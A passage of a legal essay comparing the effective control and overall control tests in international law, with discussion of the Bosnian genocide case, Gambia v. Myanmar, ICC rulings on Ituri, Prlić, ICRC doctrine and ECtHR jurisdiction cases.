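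This is a sensible response to the problem of shared aims, which had divided the trial judges in Tadić. Al-Khasawneh's point works well as advice about evidence, because a shared criminal plan is a good reason to infer control from fairly indirect signs.

It works less well as a rule of attribution. Two independent governments could agree to expel a minority from their border region without either controlling the other's army. Each would be responsible for its own part and perhaps for helping the other, but it would be strange to call one army's killings the acts of the other state. The Genocide Convention already covers such partners by prohibiting conspiracy and complicity.

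The argument also depends on what the shared purpose was. The majority thought that much of the Bosnian Serb leadership mainly wanted a larger Serb state, which required expelling Muslims but not necessarily destroying them. On that view, a looser test would most naturally attribute the expulsions to Yugoslavia, and the Court had no jurisdiction over expulsions that did not amount to genocide. Al-Khasawneh would have inferred an intent to destroy from the systematic killing of Muslims throughout Bosnia. If he was right, his case for a looser test is considerably stronger. But the majority could have accepted everything he said about shared criminal purposes and still ruled for Serbia, because it did not think Belgrade shared the purpose of destroying Muslims.

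Al-Khasawneh also believed that Milošević knew what was happening, based on Milošević's contacts with Mladić that July and on Clark's testimony. Clark said he asked Milošević how he could have let Mladić kill so many people at Srebrenica, and that Milošević answered, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. If he did say it, he had probably feared a massacre beforehand, which matters for complicity and prevention. The remark does not help show that he controlled Mladić, since it describes a general who ignored him.

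Al-Khasawneh's strongest complaint may have been that the majority did not make Serbia produce unedited records of the Supreme Defence Council, Yugoslavia's highest military body. Serbia had withheld parts of them. Nobody knows whether the missing passages would have helped Bosnia, but Al-Khasawneh thought the Court should have demanded them or, if Serbia refused, been readier to draw inferences against it. He was right to connect this with the legal test, because effective control requires evidence about particular operations, and the state denying responsibility usually holds that evidence. A court that adopts such a strict test therefore has more reason to insist on seeing the state's records.

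### Cassese against Milanović

The main academic dispute was over whether the ICTY had any good authority for overall control. Marko Milanović, an international lawyer, criticised Tadić in 2006, while Bosnia's case was pending. Cassese replied in a long footnote to his article on the 2007 judgment.

Milanović argued that the ICTY had misread Nicaragua. Like Judge McDonald in her dissent, he found two tests in the 1986 judgment, and he thought the Tadić appeal judges had criticised effective control as if it were the only one. The 2007 judgment supports them, because the Court separated the two tests and said it had been using both since 1986. But the Court was interpreting its own earlier words, and they were muddled enough to make the ICTY's mistake understandable.

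The misreading matters because it weakens one of the ICTY's arguments. The tribunal had warned that states would hide behind groups whose independence was a sham, but the complete dependence test already covers those groups. The argument for attributing to states the acts of groups with some real independence remains, and Milanović could be right about what Nicaragua meant without refuting it.

Milanović also argued that the precedents cited in Tadić did not support overall control. In Yeager, the Iranian case about revolutionary guards at the airport, he thought Iran was responsible because it had let the guards do a government's work, whether or not it controlled them. Cassese replied that the claims tribunal had attributed the guards' own acts to Iran and had in substance found that Iran controlled them, without requiring proof of specific instructions. He admitted that some passages of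 the decision were not entirely clear. Milanović's reading seems better, because the tribunal relied partly on the separate rule for absent authorities.

Milanović said that in Loizidou, the case about northern Cyprus, the European Court was deciding whether Turkey had jurisdiction there, and so whether it had human rights obligations to people there. Cassese answered that the court could not decide this without also deciding which state was responsible for the violations. But he conceded that the court had started from Turkey's control over the area and inferred control over the local authorities from that. This helps Milanović, since Turkey controlled the area with its own troops.

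Cassese also cited newer practice. Later decisions of the European Court about northern Cyprus and about Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova that Russia supported, raise the same difficulty as Loizidou. A UN report on East Timor in 1999 found that Indonesia's army was involved closely enough with local militias to make Indonesia responsible "even applying the strict standards" of the ICJ, so it is hardly evidence for a looser test.

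His best new example came from the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a body of experts that examines complaints about imprisonment. In 2000 it considered the Al-Khiam prison in southern Lebanon, which a local militia, the South Lebanon Army, ran with Israeli support. The experts concluded that the militia acted on behalf of the Israeli army, based on Israel's funding, training and intelligence links and its coordination of routine military activity with the militia. They did not require an Israeli order for each detention, so their reasoning was close to overall control, and the case involved a foreign state and an armed group. But the experts were explaining why they could address complaints to Israel, and they had no power to hold it liable. One such example is not enough to establish a rule of customary law.

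Milanović is therefore more persuasive on precedent, but that does not prove that effective control was customary law. Cassese's complaint that the ICJ simply restated its previous view is largely fair. Neither the ICJ nor the ICTY had shown that states generally accepted its test, and the ICJ's test prevailed in 2007 mainly because the ICJ was deciding the case.

Cassese also made a practical argument for overall control. A state that backs terrorists deals with small, secret cells, so it would be nearly impossible to prove that the state directed each attack. Overall control would make such a state easier to hold responsible. The test still has academic support, and Rowe (2025) again urged its adoption for state responsibility.

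Srebrenica, however, is a hard case for Cassese's argument. He reasoned that if a state finances a hierarchical group and helps plan its campaign, we can assume the group acts under the state's authority in whatever it does. The Court found that Mladić's headquarters decided to kill thousands of people without any instruction from Belgrade. Anyone who accepts the overall control test has to say that the massacre would still be Yugoslavia's act, even if the assumption behind the test was false in this case.

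### The result under overall control

The Court did not decide whether Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in July 1995. Yugoslavia certainly met the first condition, because it was still providing substantial political, military and financial support. It is less certain that it met the second, which required a role in organising, coordinating or planning the army's military activity. The Dutch report's account of the intelligence assessments suggests that the attack was coordinated with Belgrade. The Čelebići appeal described the test more loosely and emphasised a common strategy, which would also have helped Bosnia. But Belgrade's relations with the Bosnian Serbs had cooled since 1992, and the Court demanded very firm proof of charges as serious as genocide.

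ICTY judges would probably have found overall control on this evidence. The ICJ might not have, even if it had accepted that test, because most of the evidence of coordination in July 1995 was reports of what intelligence services believed.

If the Court had found overall control, the massacre would have been attributable to Yugoslavia, and the judges would have had to decide whose intent mattered. On the ordinary view of attribution, the killers' intent is enough. If a general in the Yugoslav army had committed genocide, Yugoslavia would have been responsible even if ministers in Belgrade hadn't known about it or shared his intent, just as Mexico was responsible for the officers in the Caire case. Overall control treats an armed group's acts in much the same way, and the Court had already found that the people behind the massacre had genocidal intent. On this view, Serbia would have been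 responsible for genocide.

Some of the Court's language supports the opposite reading. The Court wrote that under Article 8 a state is responsible because of the conduct of its own organs that gave the instructions or exercised the control. It also said that Serbia could be responsible on the basis of instructions from Belgrade only if they were given with specific intent. If responsibility always rests on what officials in the capital did, their intent matters too, and Bosnia would have lost even under the overall control test.

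This account of Article 8 is hard to reconcile with the article's text, which says that the conduct of the person or group "shall be considered an act of a State". Griebel and Plücken's *New Developments Regarding the Rules of Attribution?* criticised the Court for it. Milanović's reply, *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors*, says they accused the Court of not treating Article 8 as a proper rule of attribution. Their criticism has some force, at least where the state controls the group. If a state's only link to the killing is an instruction, it is reasonable to ask what the people who gave it intended. But if the state controls the group, the text of Article 8 makes the group's conduct the state's own, and it is difficult to see why the intent behind that conduct should not be attributed to the state as well.

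The choice of test could well have decided the case. Serbia was not responsible for committing genocide under effective control, but it probably would have been under overall control if the judges had accepted the evidence of coordination, even though nobody had proved that anyone in Belgrade ordered the killings or knew about the decision in time. Bosnia lost on complicity because it could not show that Yugoslav officials knew of the killers' intent. Oddly, under overall control it could have proved the graver charge, that Yugoslavia itself committed genocide, without showing that those officials knew anything about it.

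## The duty to prevent genocide: Serbia in 2007 and Myanmar in 2026

In the 2007 case, the Court held that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, although the killings were not attributable to it. The Tehran embassy judgment had divided responsibility in much the same way.

A duty to prevent genocide makes the choice between effective and overall control matter less. Without that duty, a government that pays fighters but falls just short of the control test may bear no responsibility for a massacre they commit. If the duty applies, the government can still be responsible for failing to try to stop a genocide, even when it didn't control the fighters enough to be responsible for the genocide itself. The difference between those two kinds of responsibility is still large.

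### What the duty requires

The Court described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to it, but it does not have to succeed. It is responsible if it manifestly fails to take steps within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. That capacity depends partly on how far away the state is and on the strength of its political and other links with those people. It also depends on what the law permits, so the duty does not give a state a new right to invade its neighbour.

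The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. The state cannot excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. The Court thought such a claim usually hard to prove and irrelevant anyway, partly because several states acting together might succeed even if one alone would fail.

A killing either is or is not attributable to a state, but the duty to prevent genocide varies with the state's influence over those who might commit it. The duty might require a great deal of a militia's main supplier and only a diplomatic protest from a distant government. This partly answers the worry that a loose rule would make states answer for crimes they could not stop. But a government may find it difficult to work out in advance how much effort is enough.

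The Court confined this reasoning to the Genocide Convention because the content of a duty to prevent varies between treaties. The rules on attribution are general, but a claimant who relies on a duty to prevent has to find one that binds the state and covers the harm. If a militia loots a foreign company's factory, for example, its state sponsor may have no duty to prevent the looting, and the case may then depend entirely on the control test.

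### Belgrade's influence over the Bosnian Serbs

Much of the evidence that had failed to establish control did show influence. Yugoslavia's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence over them than any other state had. In 1993, while Bosnia's case was pending, the Court had also issued two interim orders requiring Yugoslavia to ensure that armed units it directed or supported, and people under its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. Yugoslavia therefore knew two years before Srebrenica that the Court expected it to restrain people it only influenced. The Court found that Serbia had not complied with these orders. Al-Khasawneh, who thought Serbia was responsible for the genocide itself, agreed with the majority on this and on the duty to prevent.

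The duty to prevent also required less knowledge than complicity did. Bosnia had to prove only that Belgrade knew or should have known of a serious risk of genocide, not that anyone had told Belgrade about the decision to kill the prisoners. The Court thought Yugoslavia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of that risk once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy Srebrenica, because they knew of the deep hatred between Serbs and Muslims in the area. Bildt had also told Milošević of his serious concern at a meeting on 14 July, which the Court had found unhelpful as evidence of control.

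Serbia argued that it had been powerless. The Court did not think this was consistent with Serbia's known influence over the Bosnian Serb army, and Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to avert the killings. The independence of the Bosnian Serb leaders had helped Serbia on attribution, but it was a weak defense on the duty to prevent, because a government that does not control an army can still warn its commanders or threaten to stop paying them.

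Serbia's duty to prevent genocide began when there was a serious risk of it, rather than with the decision to kill. That risk already existed while the attack on the town was under way. This weakens the otherwise reasonable defence that Serbia had little time to act because the executions took only a few days.

### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Bosnia asked for compensation for the damage the genocide had caused. The Court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's failure and that damage, so it had to be reasonably sure that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing its duty. Serbia had significant means of influence, but nobody had shown that they would have been enough in July 1995. The Court therefore ordered no payment for the failure to prevent, and treated its declaration that Serbia had breached the duty as appropriate satisfaction.

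Serbia could not defend itself by saying that its efforts would have failed, but it did not have to pay compensation because they might have failed. The two rulings are compatible, though they look inconsistent at first, because one concerned what Serbia did and the other concerned the harm that followed. Together, they mean that a state can breach the duty without owing compensation if its efforts might have failed anyway.

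A claimant most needs the duty to prevent when a state had influence over an armed group without controlling it, but compensation is hardest to obtain in these cases. If a sponsor could certainly have stopped its militia, causation is easy to prove, but the claimant may then also have good evidence of control. Even without control, a state that supplies all of a militia's fuel might be able to stop an attack it did not plan. Bosnia did not prove that Yugoslavia had such power over the executions. A court could award part of the damages for a lost chance of preventing the harm, as some national courts do when a doctor misses a treatable illness, but the ICJ did not.

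### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's security forces began what they called clearance operations. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, reports that the Court accepted an estimate that these forces killed at least 10,000 people, that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

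The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ in November 2019 on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's 57 members, although Myanmar had not injured The Gambia itself. In 2022 the Court allowed the case to continue because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing and punishing genocide. On 19 November 2026 it held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide, a finding it had never before made against a state.

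The Court did not need a control test for this part of the judgment. It found that Myanmar's security forces had committed genocide, and because soldiers are organs of the state, Myanmar was responsible. The Court found three kinds of genocidal act: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. It rejected the fourth allegation, that Myanmar had deliberately imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group, for lack of proof.

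The judges disagreed mainly about intent. deHahn (2026) reports in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* that the Court found the security forces had killed 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in the country. The majority inferred intent to destroy a substantial part of the group from these killings and other evidence, including sexual violence, attacks on children, and the burning of Rohingya villages while non-Rohingya areas in the same places were untouched. The six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the forces' conduct.

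Milanović, the critic of Tadić, discussed the disagreement in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. He thinks the Court kept its strict test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but assessed the evidence more flexibly than in the Bosnian case. He also thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether Bosnia would have won under this approach.

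The answer also bears on the dispute about control. If the Court had inferred genocidal intent from the atrocities of 1992 as well as from Srebrenica, it would have had to examine Belgrade's role in 1992, when its ties with the Bosnian Serb army were closer. Bosnia might then have had a much better chance of proving Serbia responsible, even under the effective control test.

### The civilians who joined the attacks

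Civilians joined the security forces in the 2017 attacks. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain these civilians, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. *ICJ*, by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM), gives a similar account and adds that Myanmar failed to punish genocide by the civilians. Amos (2026) reports in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* that the Court found Myanmar knew or should have known of a serious risk.

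None of these accounts mentions a finding that the civilians' acts were Myanmar's own, or a test of Myanmar's control over the civilians. The table of contents of the International Court of Justice's judgment has no heading on attribution and lists prevention among Myanmar's "other obligations". The separate finding on prevention also suggests that the Court treated the civilians as outsiders. If their acts had been attributable to Myanmar, they would have been part of the genocide it committed, and the Court would have had little reason to ask whether Myanmar had tried to prevent them.

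The effective control and overall control tests might have led to the same result here. A crowd of villagers is not an organised armed group, so the Tadić judges would probably also have looked for specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

The Gambia might even have had a reasonable argument under the ICJ's own test. If army officers ran an attack on a village and told civilians which houses to burn, the civilians were acting on the state's instructions. Even without such instructions, the army may have directed the civilians if their part was integral to an operation it was running. But some may have followed the soldiers in and killed for their own reasons. A court would have to decide this village by village, probably with little evidence of who said what to whom. The duty to prevent makes that unnecessary, because it is enough that Myanmar could see the danger, had the means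 to restrain the civilians and did nothing.

Myanmar's failure was also easier to prove than Serbia's, because the attacks took place on its own territory with its own forces present. The Court was already considering people outside the army in January 2020, when it issued an interim order telling Myanmar to ensure that irregular armed units, as well as its military, refrained from genocide.

### Whether a serious risk is enough for a breach

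In 2007 the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when there is a serious risk of it, but that a state is responsible for a breach only if genocide takes place. It relied on a rule in the International Law Commission's articles that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs.

The Court seems to have changed its position on the duty to prevent genocide in 2026. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Milanović identifies one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law, which concerns this duty. In *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026), Pavlopoulos writes that the Court recognised that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. Presumably both are describing the same change.

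Suppose two governments each arm a militia, receive the same warning that their militia is about to exterminate a minority, and do nothing. One militia carries out the massacre, but a rival army defeats the other before it can start. On the 2007 view, only the first government has breached its duty, which is an odd result for a duty of conduct because both governments behaved identically. On the newer view, both governments have breached it, and a court could find a breach while the people in danger were still alive.

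The newer view fits a duty of conduct better, but the older view has some merit. It seems strange to say that a state failed to prevent a genocide that never happened. Under the newer view, judges would also have to decide how serious a risk was when it never materialised, which would involve guessing what the militia would have done. Since any party to the Convention can sue another, governments might face claims from their rivals over massacres that never took place. Courts will therefore need to be fairly strict about what counts as a serious risk.

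The change probably made little difference to Myanmar, because genocide occurred there. It could have helped The Gambia with the civilians if there was little proof of their own intent. Otherwise, the new rule was not necessary to the result. The Court had made much the same complaint about the ICTY's views on state responsibility.

A serious-risk standard could matter more to states outside a conflict. In Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026), Mark Kersten emphasises that all states must act to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it, and argues that the risk in Gaza has been obvious for years. On the 2007 view, a claim that another state had failed to prevent genocide there could succeed only if the claimant proved that genocide had occurred. If a serious risk is enough, the claimant would not have to prove this but would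 still have to show that the other state had influence and failed to use it.

### Stigma and reparation

A finding that a state failed to prevent genocide is still much less serious than a finding that it committed genocide. Amos describes the 2026 ruling as a finding no international court had ever made about a state, and mentions the 2007 finding against Serbia only as a contrast. A government that cares about its reputation would much rather be in Serbia's position than Myanmar's.

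The two cases differ even more clearly on reparation. The Court ordered Myanmar to allow displaced Rohingya to return safely and voluntarily, to restore or replace their property, and to pay compensation for damage that restitution could not repair. It refused The Gambia's request that Myanmar give citizenship to all Rohingya. The Court will determine the amount of compensation later, and Myanmar has two years to report on its measures. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig note in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Because Myanmar had also committed genocide, these orders do not show what a state would owe if it had only failed to prevent it.

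Myanmar may also be unable to do everything the Court ordered. Liljeblad (2026) points out in *Foreseeing Outcomes* that the state no longer controls much of the land to which the Rohingya might return. The judgment does not bind the Arakan Army, one of the forces competing for power in Myanmar.

The choice of control test could have determined whether Serbia owed Bosnia a great deal of compensation. If the Court had attributed the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, the killings would have been Serbia's own act. Bosnia would not have had to prove that Belgrade could have stopped Mladić, and it could easily have shown the causal link that it failed to establish.

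## The International Criminal Court: overall control for classifying conflicts

The International Criminal Court (ICC) had both control tests to draw on when it held its first trial, of Thomas Lubanga, president of the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC). The UPC took power in September 2002 in Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The judges found that the UPC's armed wing recruited children under 15, some by force, until August 2003. Because Uganda, Rwanda and the Congolese government had all supported armed groups in the district, the judges also had to decide whether the war was international or internal.

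Whether the conflict was international or internal mattered little for Lubanga, because the Rome Statute makes recruiting children a crime in both kinds of war. The prosecution had charged him only with the version for internal wars. In January 2007 the pre-trial judges decided that the conflict had been international until 2 June 2003, because Uganda was occupying Ituri, and internal after that. They sent him to trial on both versions. They also adopted overall control as the test for whether an armed group acts for a foreign state. Four weeks later the ICJ rejected that test for attributing a group's acts to a state but suggested that it might suit classifying conflicts.

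### The armed groups in Ituri

In *Lubanga*, the trial judges called overall control "the correct approach" for deciding whether a foreign state's part in an internal war has made it international (judgment of 14 March 2012, paragraph 541, reproduced in Breitenbücher, *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Lubanga*). They took the test from *Tadić*, which required a state to support an armed group and also help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions.

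An international war was harder to prove in Ituri than in Bosnia. In Bosnia one side was a recognised government, so the war was international if Yugoslavia controlled the other. In Ituri the UPC mostly fought other armed groups. The judges held that a conflict is international only if two states oppose each other, directly or through groups that act for them, so they looked for state control on both sides.

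| Armed group | Evidence of support | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| UPC, from Uganda | Training and weapons; Ugandan troops helped it fight in Bunia, the main town, in August 2002 | No evidence that Uganda helped plan its operations; Ugandan troops fought against it in March 2003 |
| UPC, from Rwanda | Uniforms, training and weapons, some of them dropped by air | Only one witness connected Rwanda with the planning of an operation |
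| Congolese Popular Army, a rebel force that fought the UPC | Trainers and weapons from the Congolese government | The support was too limited |
| Patriotic Resistance Force in Ituri (FRPI) and other militias from the Lendu and related communities | Help from individual Ugandan commanders; possibly supplies from the Congolese government | An expert testified that Uganda could not control them; the government's support was too limited |

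The witness on Rwanda had heard that Rwanda had ordered the UPC to capture the town of Mongbwalu, and that the UPC would receive everything it needed if it succeeded, but nobody confirmed this. The judges concluded that the evidence did not establish even a prima facie case of overall control by Rwanda or Uganda.

The alleged order would have been better evidence under the ICJ's test than under the ICTY's. An order to take one town suggests that a state directed one operation, which is the question under the International Law Commission's Article 8. Such an order does not show that the state regularly helped to run the group's campaign. Effective control is usually harder to prove than overall control, but a state could have it over a single operation by a group that it does not control overall.

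The ICC later tried Bosco Ntaganda, a commander in the same group. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Bosco Ntaganda*, the judges found that the group's founders had met in Kampala, Uganda, to discuss how to take control of Ituri, and that they took steps to obtain weapons from Rwanda. This suggests that the founders had their own plans and were looking for suppliers, though it is little evidence of who planned the group's later operations.

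Gérard Prunier, the expert in Lubanga's trial, testified that the DRC, Uganda and Rwanda had fought through "proxies". He also wrote that Uganda "obviously lost control of its proxies" after August 2002. People often call a group a proxy because it takes a foreign government's weapons and fights that government's enemies, but overall control requires more.

Uganda also had its own troops in Ituri, who held Bunia's airport from September 2002 until May 2003. The trial judges ruled that the troops' presence could create an international conflict between Uganda and the DRC without making the UPC's separate war against other armed groups international. They classified that war as internal for the whole period, rejecting the pre-trial judges' view.

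### Bogoro and the Ugandan occupation

Other ICC judges examined the same war in 2014, when they tried Germain Katanga over an attack on the village of Bogoro on 24 February 2003. Bobillier's *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Germain Katanga* reproduces their reasoning. The attackers included fighters from the Ngiti militia, also called the FRPI, and their enemy was the UPC.

These judges found that Uganda had helped set up, train and arm the UPC but had stopped supporting it several months before the attack. Rwanda had provided weapons, ammunition and training from December 2002. Some evidence suggested that Rwanda had also intervened in the UPC's command structure, which would have helped show overall control. But most of this evidence was too general, and the judges would not rely on one witness for the rest.

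Because no state controlled the UPC, the judges did not have to decide whether the Congolese government controlled the Ngiti militia. That question may have been harder to decide. One witness testified that President Joseph Kabila had arranged to send weapons and officers for a campaign to drive the UPC out of Ituri.

The judges also found that Uganda had occupied Ituri without the DRC's agreement, which made the conflict between the two states international. But from January 2003 the DRC consented to Ugandan operations against the UPC. Ugandan troops attacked the group at Mandro on 4 March and at Bunia two days later. The judges classified this fighting as internal because the two governments were on the same side. The Ugandan army therefore had to follow the law of occupation in Ituri and the law of internal war in its battles with the UPC.

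Lubanga and Katanga show which test the ICC uses, but they are weak evidence of how much the choice matters. The judges did not find enough foreign involvement to meet even the looser test, overall control, so the conflicts would have been internal under effective control too.

### Croatia's role in Bosnia

The choice of test mattered more in Prlić, the ICTY's final case. The defendants were six leaders of Herceg-Bosna, a territory Bosnian Croats had proclaimed within Bosnia. Their army, the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), had fought the Bosnian government's army. According to SENSE's *Drama as Tribunal Delivers Its Last Verdict*, the trial judges had sentenced the six to a total of 111 years in prison. On 29 November 2017 the appeal judges upheld almost all the convictions, the ICTY announced that day.

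The trial judges had treated the war as international because Croatian soldiers had fought alongside the HVO and because Croatia had overall control of the HVO. Two defendants, Slobodan Praljak and Valentin Ćorić, argued on appeal that the tribunal should have used the ICJ's effective control test. The ICTY (2017) answered that it had no cogent reason to abandon a settled precedent. It observed that the ICJ had taken no position on whether overall control was the correct test for classifying a war, and that the ICC had adopted overall control.

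This defence of overall control was narrower than the one in Tadić. In answering Praljak and Ćorić, the 2017 judges neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that the same test must govern state responsibility. They described overall control only as a way to classify a war, which let them keep their test without contradicting the ICJ again.

The prosecution's evidence resembled the evidence about Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. Croatian officers held posts in the HVO, including on its main staff, and Croatia kept paying the soldiers it had transferred. The defendants said these men were volunteers. According to the prosecution, the trial judges had found that Croatia called them volunteers to hide its involvement.

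Milivoj Petković, another defendant, argued that the war was between two equal Bosnian entities, neither of them a government. If he had been right, the case would have been more like Ituri. The judges replied that other states recognised the government of Alija Izetbegović, whose army was fighting the HVO. Croatia's control of the HVO therefore placed two states on opposite sides.

The appeal judges also held that the trial judges were wrong to classify the war separately in each municipality. Once the war was international, the rules on grave breaches applied throughout Bosnia to any crime closely connected with it, including crimes in places where nobody was fighting. This is compatible with the ICC's approach, because a war can cover many places, including some that also contain separate wars between different parties.

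### The Red Cross position

No central authority decides whether a war is international. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a right under the Geneva Conventions to visit prisoners of war, makes its own assessment using the overall control test and usually tells the parties its conclusion. A Dutch court also used the test in 2022, in the trial over the downing of flight MH17.

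The ICRC set out its position in its updated commentary on the First Geneva Convention in 2016. Ferraro (2015), one of its legal advisers, had explained the reasons in more detail in *The ICRC's legal position on the notion of armed conflict*. He argued that effective control would be virtually impossible to prove for every operation in a war, and that overall control suits classification because it concerns the group as a whole. Judges classify a war by looking at the fighting between its parties over time, so it makes sense to ask about a state's general relationship with a group instead of its part in one attack.

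Ferraro explained that the ICRC classifies each pair of opponents separately, much as the ICC did in Ituri. The ICRC has therefore stopped using the phrase "internationalized internal armed conflict", which wrongly suggests that the rules for international wars apply to everyone involved once a foreign state joins.

The ICRC restated its position in *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) that selling or donating weapons to one side does not start an international war. It also holds that if a state has overall control of a group fighting another state, the war is between the two states, and the group's members are equivalent to the controlling state's agents. The controlling state can even be an occupying power if the group holds territory for it. The trial judges in Prlić had reached a similar conclusion about Croatia and the HVO.

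In a footnote, the ICRC wrote that the ICJ had found overall control "dispositive" for classifying conflicts. That overstates the ICJ's view, because the court took no position on the question.

### A worked example

Suppose a government pays and arms a militia in a neighbouring country, and its officers help plan the militia's campaign to capture a valley. During the campaign, one unit takes a village and locks forty residents in the school, and the unit's commander has them shot. The government's officers play no part in the attack on the village and do not know about the prisoners.

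A criminal court would probably find that the foreign government had overall control of the militia, which would make the war international. The forty villagers would then be protected persons, because they were in the hands of a militia acting for a state of which they were not nationals. The court could convict the commander of wilful killing as a grave breach.

The villagers' own government might then sue the foreign government at the ICJ for the killings. It would have to prove that the foreign government gave instructions for the operation in which they happened, or directed or effectively controlled that operation. The suit would probably fail even if the judges treated the whole campaign as a single operation, because help with planning was not enough in Nicaragua. The shootings would then not count as the foreign government's act, even though it was a party to the war.

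The claimant could still argue that the foreign government should have restrained the militia, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the rules as well as follow them. But as Bosnia found, compensation is harder to win for failing to prevent killings than for the killings themselves.

### Should one test answer both questions?

Critics find this result incoherent. The criminal court treated the villagers as the foreign government's prisoners only because the militia was holding them on that government's behalf. It is hard to see how the militia can be acting for the government when it locks the school door but not when it opens fire. The Tadić appeal judges, including Cassese, would avoid the problem by using overall control for both questions. Praljak and Ćorić's argument would avoid it by using effective control for both, but then many wars that a foreign state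 helps to run would still be classified as internal.

The ICRC's explanation makes the problem worse. Ferraro relies on the law of attribution to connect a group with a state, and writes that overall control allows the group's actions as a whole to be attributed to that state. The ICJ rejected this view in 2007. Ferraro correctly answers that the ICJ left room for using overall control to classify conflicts, but the court did not say that the group's acts are then attributable to the state.

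Ferraro also reports two objections from what he calls a minority of scholars. They think it is a mistake to use secondary rules about responsibility to decide when primary rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, apply. They also point out that, for the ICJ, only complete dependence makes all of a group's conduct attributable to a state. The first objection offers a possible solution, because if the laws of war had their own test for classifying conflicts, it would not need to match the test for attribution. The second is a strong objection to the claim that overall control makes fighters agents of a state.

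Supporters of separate tests for classifying conflicts and attributing conduct can argue that mistakes have different consequences. Wrongly classifying a war as international seldom does much harm to the people who gain protection from that classification, whereas wrongly attributing a massacre to a state makes it liable for something it had no part in. A state can also help run one side of a war for years without being involved in a particular act by one unit.

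This defence is persuasive as policy, but as law it works best if overall control is only a rule about when a state is a party to a war and does not imply that the militia's members are the state's agents. The Tadić judges thought that the laws of war contained no such rule. The ICTY, the ICC and the ICRC have all since used overall control to classify conflicts, which is some evidence that such a rule has developed, although the practice of courts and a humanitarian organisation is not the same as the practice of states.

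Even then, a difficulty would remain, because a 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state at war responsible for everything done by members of its armed forces. A claimant could argue that a militia that makes a state a party to a war must be part of that state's forces. The state would have to reply that the militia fights the state's war without belonging to its army, which would be an uncomfortable argument in the villagers' case.

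## Eastern Ukraine and flight MH17: one conflict before several bodies

In the spring of 2014 armed groups seized public buildings and towns in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. They held referendums on 11 May and then declared two independent states, the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR) and the Luhansk People's Republic (LPR). Ukraine's army fought to recover the territory. On 17 July Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a missile hit it over the Donetsk region, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch.

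Russia denied any involvement. Four bodies have since ruled on parts of what happened: the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), a Dutch criminal court, the governing council of the UN's aviation agency, and the ICJ. Nicaragua and Tadić concerned different wars, so it was hard to tell how much of the courts' disagreement came from the facts. The rulings on eastern Ukraine concern the same facts and differ only in the legal questions they address.

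### Effective control of territory

A state that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights owes its duties to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which normally means everyone on its own territory. The ECtHR also extends jurisdiction to land abroad that a state effectively controls through its own army or a subordinate local administration. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the court explained that a state with such control must secure all Convention rights in the area, because it has power over the whole territory.

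The test comes from *Loizidou*, the northern Cyprus case that the ICTY cited in *Tadić*. According to a summary of the judgment, *Loizidou v Turkey (Merits)*, more than 30,000 Turkish soldiers were on active duty there, and the army's control of the area made Turkey responsible for the local authorities' policies and actions.

In *Ilaşcu* (2004), the ECtHR applied the test to Transdniestria, where Russia had far fewer troops. The separatist authorities had detained, ill-treated and convicted four Moldovans. The court held Russia responsible because the separatist administration was at least under Russia's decisive influence and survived on Russian support. Moldova also kept some duties because the territory was still legally Moldovan. The court restated these in *Case of Paduret v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2017) as a duty to take diplomatic, economic, judicial and similar steps.

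The ECtHR compared its test with the ICJ's in *Case of Catan and Others v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2012). Transdniestria's separatist authorities had closed schools that taught in Moldovan with the Latin alphabet, and pupils and parents sued both states. Russia relied on the ICJ's Bosnian judgment and argued that it could have effective control only if the separatist government was in effect a Russian organ. The ECtHR answered that it had never treated the two tests as the same, because the ICJ had been deciding when conduct is attributable to a state, while the ECtHR was deciding whether the pupils were within Russia's jurisdiction. It then found that Russia had violated the right to education, although there was no evidence that Russian officials had taken part in the closures or approved of the language policy.

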